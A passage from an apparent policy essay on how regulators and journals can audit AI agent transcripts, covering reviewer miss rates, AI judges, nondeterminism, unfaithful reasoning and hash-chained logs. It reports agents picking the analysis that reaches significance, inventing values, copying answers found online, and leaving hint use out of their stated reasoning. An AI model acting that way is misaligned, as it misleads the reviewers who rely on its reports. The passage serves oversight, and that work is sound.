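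Sampling suits work in which an agent does the same task thousands of times, such as sorting reports of side effects. It would also have suited the humanities grants, for which ChatGPT gave 1,162 answers, each only a sentence or so long. If a tenth of those answers had been wrong, a random sample of 29 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend looking where faults are likely, for example at agents that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. This is a good way to find faults, but a sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate how common they are.

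### How often reviewers miss a fault

Experiments suggest that people who read transcripts miss a lot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent that displayed each step and let them intervene at any time. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

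Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a better display and tested it on another 12 people. These participants found errors faster but were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. This matters for agencies because a long, orderly transcript could make a reviewer trust a bad result more than they would have without it.

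*HANSEL* (2026) tested people on the leaderboard's own logs. Fourteen people at a research university each checked eight answers from web agents, half of them wrong, with five minutes for each. They ended with the right answer in 88 of 112 cases (79%). With a tool that reopened the relevant web pages and highlighted the evidence, they were clearly faster. They were right in 46 of 56 cases with the tool and 42 of 56 with an ordinary display, a difference that could easily be chance. The questions were everyday ones about prices and products. A trained inspector with a whole day might do better, though the material would also be harder. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 software developers described spot-checking their agents' work and relying on rules of thumb.

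AI reviewers read much faster than people, but their accuracy varies widely. Badave and colleagues compared a language model's verdicts with those of people who independently judged the same 224 runs. The model flagged 141 of the 153 runs in which people found a fault (92%), but it also flagged 36 of the 71 runs that people considered clean. It did worst on faults of logic. Among the runs that both had flagged, people found 19 in which a conclusion didn't follow from its premises, and the model identified that problem in only four. The agent makes this kind of error in line 7 of the painkiller transcript, where it decides to report analysis D because its result is significant.

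An AI reviewer can notice a fault that its scoring categories don't cover. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic check passed everything, and people then found 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI reviewer noted suspected bugs in 125. It could score conversations only on intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The final pass-or-fail check ignored those scores. An agency could make the same mistake by asking its AI reviewer whether the reported analysis was valid but not whether the agent had run other analyses.

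Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) shows how much a review depends on what the reviewer is given and told to do. Mohammadi inserted faults into the runs of a simulated support desk, including four kinds that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that received only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the clean runs at the same rate because they looked identical to it. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these four kinds and none of 100 clean runs. Real submissions are messier than a scripted support desk, but there too, a reviewer who sees only the report can't find a fault that leaves the report unchanged.

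Finding the exact step that went wrong is harder than finding a bad run. The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identified the right step in 50.0% of failed runs. *FALAT* (2026) reports 46.0% on one set of runs and 29.1% on a harder one. Someone still has to read the passages around a flag. Dubois and colleagues advise making the AI reviewer quote the lines it relies on, because it sometimes reports things that aren't in the transcript. They also advise having people read some of the transcripts it didn't flag, something the leaderboard's check did not include.

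Simple programs that search logs by fixed rules can also miss things agents do. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that was sometimes wrong. The agents often replaced a wrong result with the right one without using the calculator again or mentioning the error. A program that looked for repeated calculations recorded no checking in these cases. Its labels agreed poorly with those of human reviewers (κ = 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

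### Running the same prompt again

A reviewer can't rely on rerunning a prompt in place of reading the transcript, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. This happens even at temperature 0. Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and at 0 a model should always choose the most likely one. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic". It also describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process many requests together in batches of varying size. When the lab used software that made the calculation independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran about a third slower.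 Commercial services currently don't guarantee identical answers.

The amount of variation depends on the model. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), one small model gave distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at temperature 0 and another in about 9%. Some of these differences affect only the wording, but others change the result. When Adeniji and colleagues repeated identical runs at temperature 0, one model's answers switched between right and wrong on 8% of the questions. A small early difference can also lead an agent to open another file or try another method, so longer runs have more chances to diverge.

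Users can't always choose the temperature either. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0, according to *M-GATE* (2026), and Adeniji and colleagues had to run one model at the supplier's default for the same reason.

The model may also have changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that one supplier, Together AI, replaced the DeepSeek R1 model with a newer version on the day the newer version was released, and kept the old name. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various suppliers, could use a more heavily compressed copy of a model for one call than for the next. Suppliers also retire old models. A drug company could let a reviewer rerun its agent years later by using a model with published weights and keeping a copy, but then it couldn't use the best commercial models.

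The agent's calculations are much easier to repeat than its choices. Adeniji and colleagues replayed every recorded tool call from 10,881 runs and got the same result each time. They designed their tools to allow this, but a standard statistical analysis is just as repeatable with the same data and software. A reviewer with the painkiller transcript and the patients' data could rerun analyses A, B, C and D and confirm the numbers in lines 3 to 6. The rerun would show the reviewer if the company had changed the p-value of analysis A, but not if it had deleted that analysis from the transcript.

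### What the reasoning leaves out

Line 7 of the painkiller transcript contains the agent's reason for choosing D. Many real logs have no such line for a reviewer to rely on, because some suppliers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested how well agents recover from earlier errors. An AI judge measured how often agents recognised those errors by looking for explicit statements in their reasoning, so an agent's score depended partly on how much reasoning its software exposed.

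Even a complete record of a model's reasoning can omit what decided its answer. Researchers test this by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer, and examining cases where the model follows it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had swayed one of 12 models with published weights. The model's thinking diverged from the answer it gave the user in 55.4% of these cases, with rates ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that models can appear faithful and still omit key factors, and that internal reasoning may be more faithful than visible output. A log of only the visible answers is therefore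 a poor substitute for one that includes the thinking.

These experiments used quiz questions with planted hints, and a model working through a long analysis may depend more on what it writes down. Still, a regulator shouldn't treat the written reasoning as a reliable admission, or assume the agent did nothing wrong because the reasoning contains no admission. If line 7 had read, "D is an established method for missing scores. Report D," it would have been true and looked harmless. But the reviewer would still have lines 3 to 6, in which the agent ran three analyses that missed the threshold and stopped after the first one that met it. The software records these tool calls, so they don't depend on the model's account of itself.

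### Sealing a log

Anyone who controls a log can edit it, so a recipient needs a way to detect changes. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a text, which changes if anyone alters a single character. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for agents that works roughly like this:

1. The software numbers the first entry in the log and calculates a hash from the number, the content and a fixed starting value.
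2. For the second entry, it calculates a hash from that entry's number and content and the hash of the first entry.
3. It does the same for each later entry, so every hash depends on everything before it.
4. The company gives the latest hash to an outsider, who can't learn the contents from it.
5. An inspector later recalculates the whole chain and compares the final hash with the outsider's copy.

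If the painkiller company deleted line 5 after the run, the numbering would jump from 4 to 6, and the hash of line 6 would no longer match. The company could renumber the entries and recalculate every later hash, but then the final hash would differ from the one the outsider holds. Without step 4, a careful forger with full access to the log could make these changes undetected.

The technique is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to prove when a document was created, and Certificate Transparency now uses a related log across the internet. The outsider in step 4 can be a timestamping service, which certifies that a hash existed at a certain time. If the statistician had a prompt timestamped before the patients' scores existed, FDA could be sure that its author had not seen the results.

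A hash chain can also address some of the objections about privacy and privilege. In aiAuthZ, the chain covers a hash of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase the content later and the chain still verifies. A company could blank out a patient's details or a lawyer's question this way, and the recipient would still know that an entry existed and where it came in the sequence. If a judge ordered the company to produce the missing text, the hash would show whether the text it produced was the original.

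But a sealed log can still be incomplete, because its hash chain protects only what somebody put into it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a second log kept outside the software exposed all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an organisation that runs its own log still has to be trusted.

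For a drug regulator, the main danger is a missing run. The painkiller company could run its agent ten times, seal each log and file only the one it liked best, and every hash in that log would be correct. The regulator can rule this out only if somebody other than the company knows how many runs there were. The model's supplier might know, if it kept a log of the company's requests. An independent organisation could also hold the patients' scores and record every program that opened them, and a company could then hide a run only if it had secretly copied the data. This arrangement would be expensive, so it makes sense mainly for the few trials on which an approval depends.

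### Which checks need the transcript

Much of what the leaderboard's logs revealed could have been found without them. The made-up numbers were in the edited script, and anyone who compared the GPT-5 agent's code with its instructions could have noticed the different method. The leaked test questions were in a file included in the prompt, and the airline's booking system recorded the wrong payment. But the agents that found the answer online could be identified only from the log of web pages they opened, because a correct answer looks the same whether an agent worked it out or copied it.

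| Question | Are the data and final code enough? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reported number follow from the data? | Yes | Nothing |
| Did the agent invent a value or change the method? | Usually | The instructions or analysis plan, for comparison |
| Would other reasonable methods give the same answer? | Yes | A reviewer with time to run them |
| Does the agent tend to choose favourable results? | No | All prompts, the same model version and its settings |
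| Did the agent copy the answer from somewhere? | No | The tool calls |
| When did the author or agent settle on the method? | No | A timestamped plan or transcript |
| How many analyses came before the reported one? | No | The tool calls from every run |

FDA's reviewers have the patients' data, so they could run analyses A, B and C themselves and discover that the drug's benefit depends on how they treat the missing scores, without knowing that the company's agent had already found this. A recipient with the data and enough skilled staff therefore needs transcripts less than a journal reviewer who receives only the paper.

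A program can extract the list of analyses that an agency or journal might ask for, so nobody has to read 86,000 words to answer the last question. The program needs careful rules, because a search for p-values would miss an estimate printed without one. The agency or journal would still have to take the company's word that the list was complete, unless someone outside the company had also kept a log.
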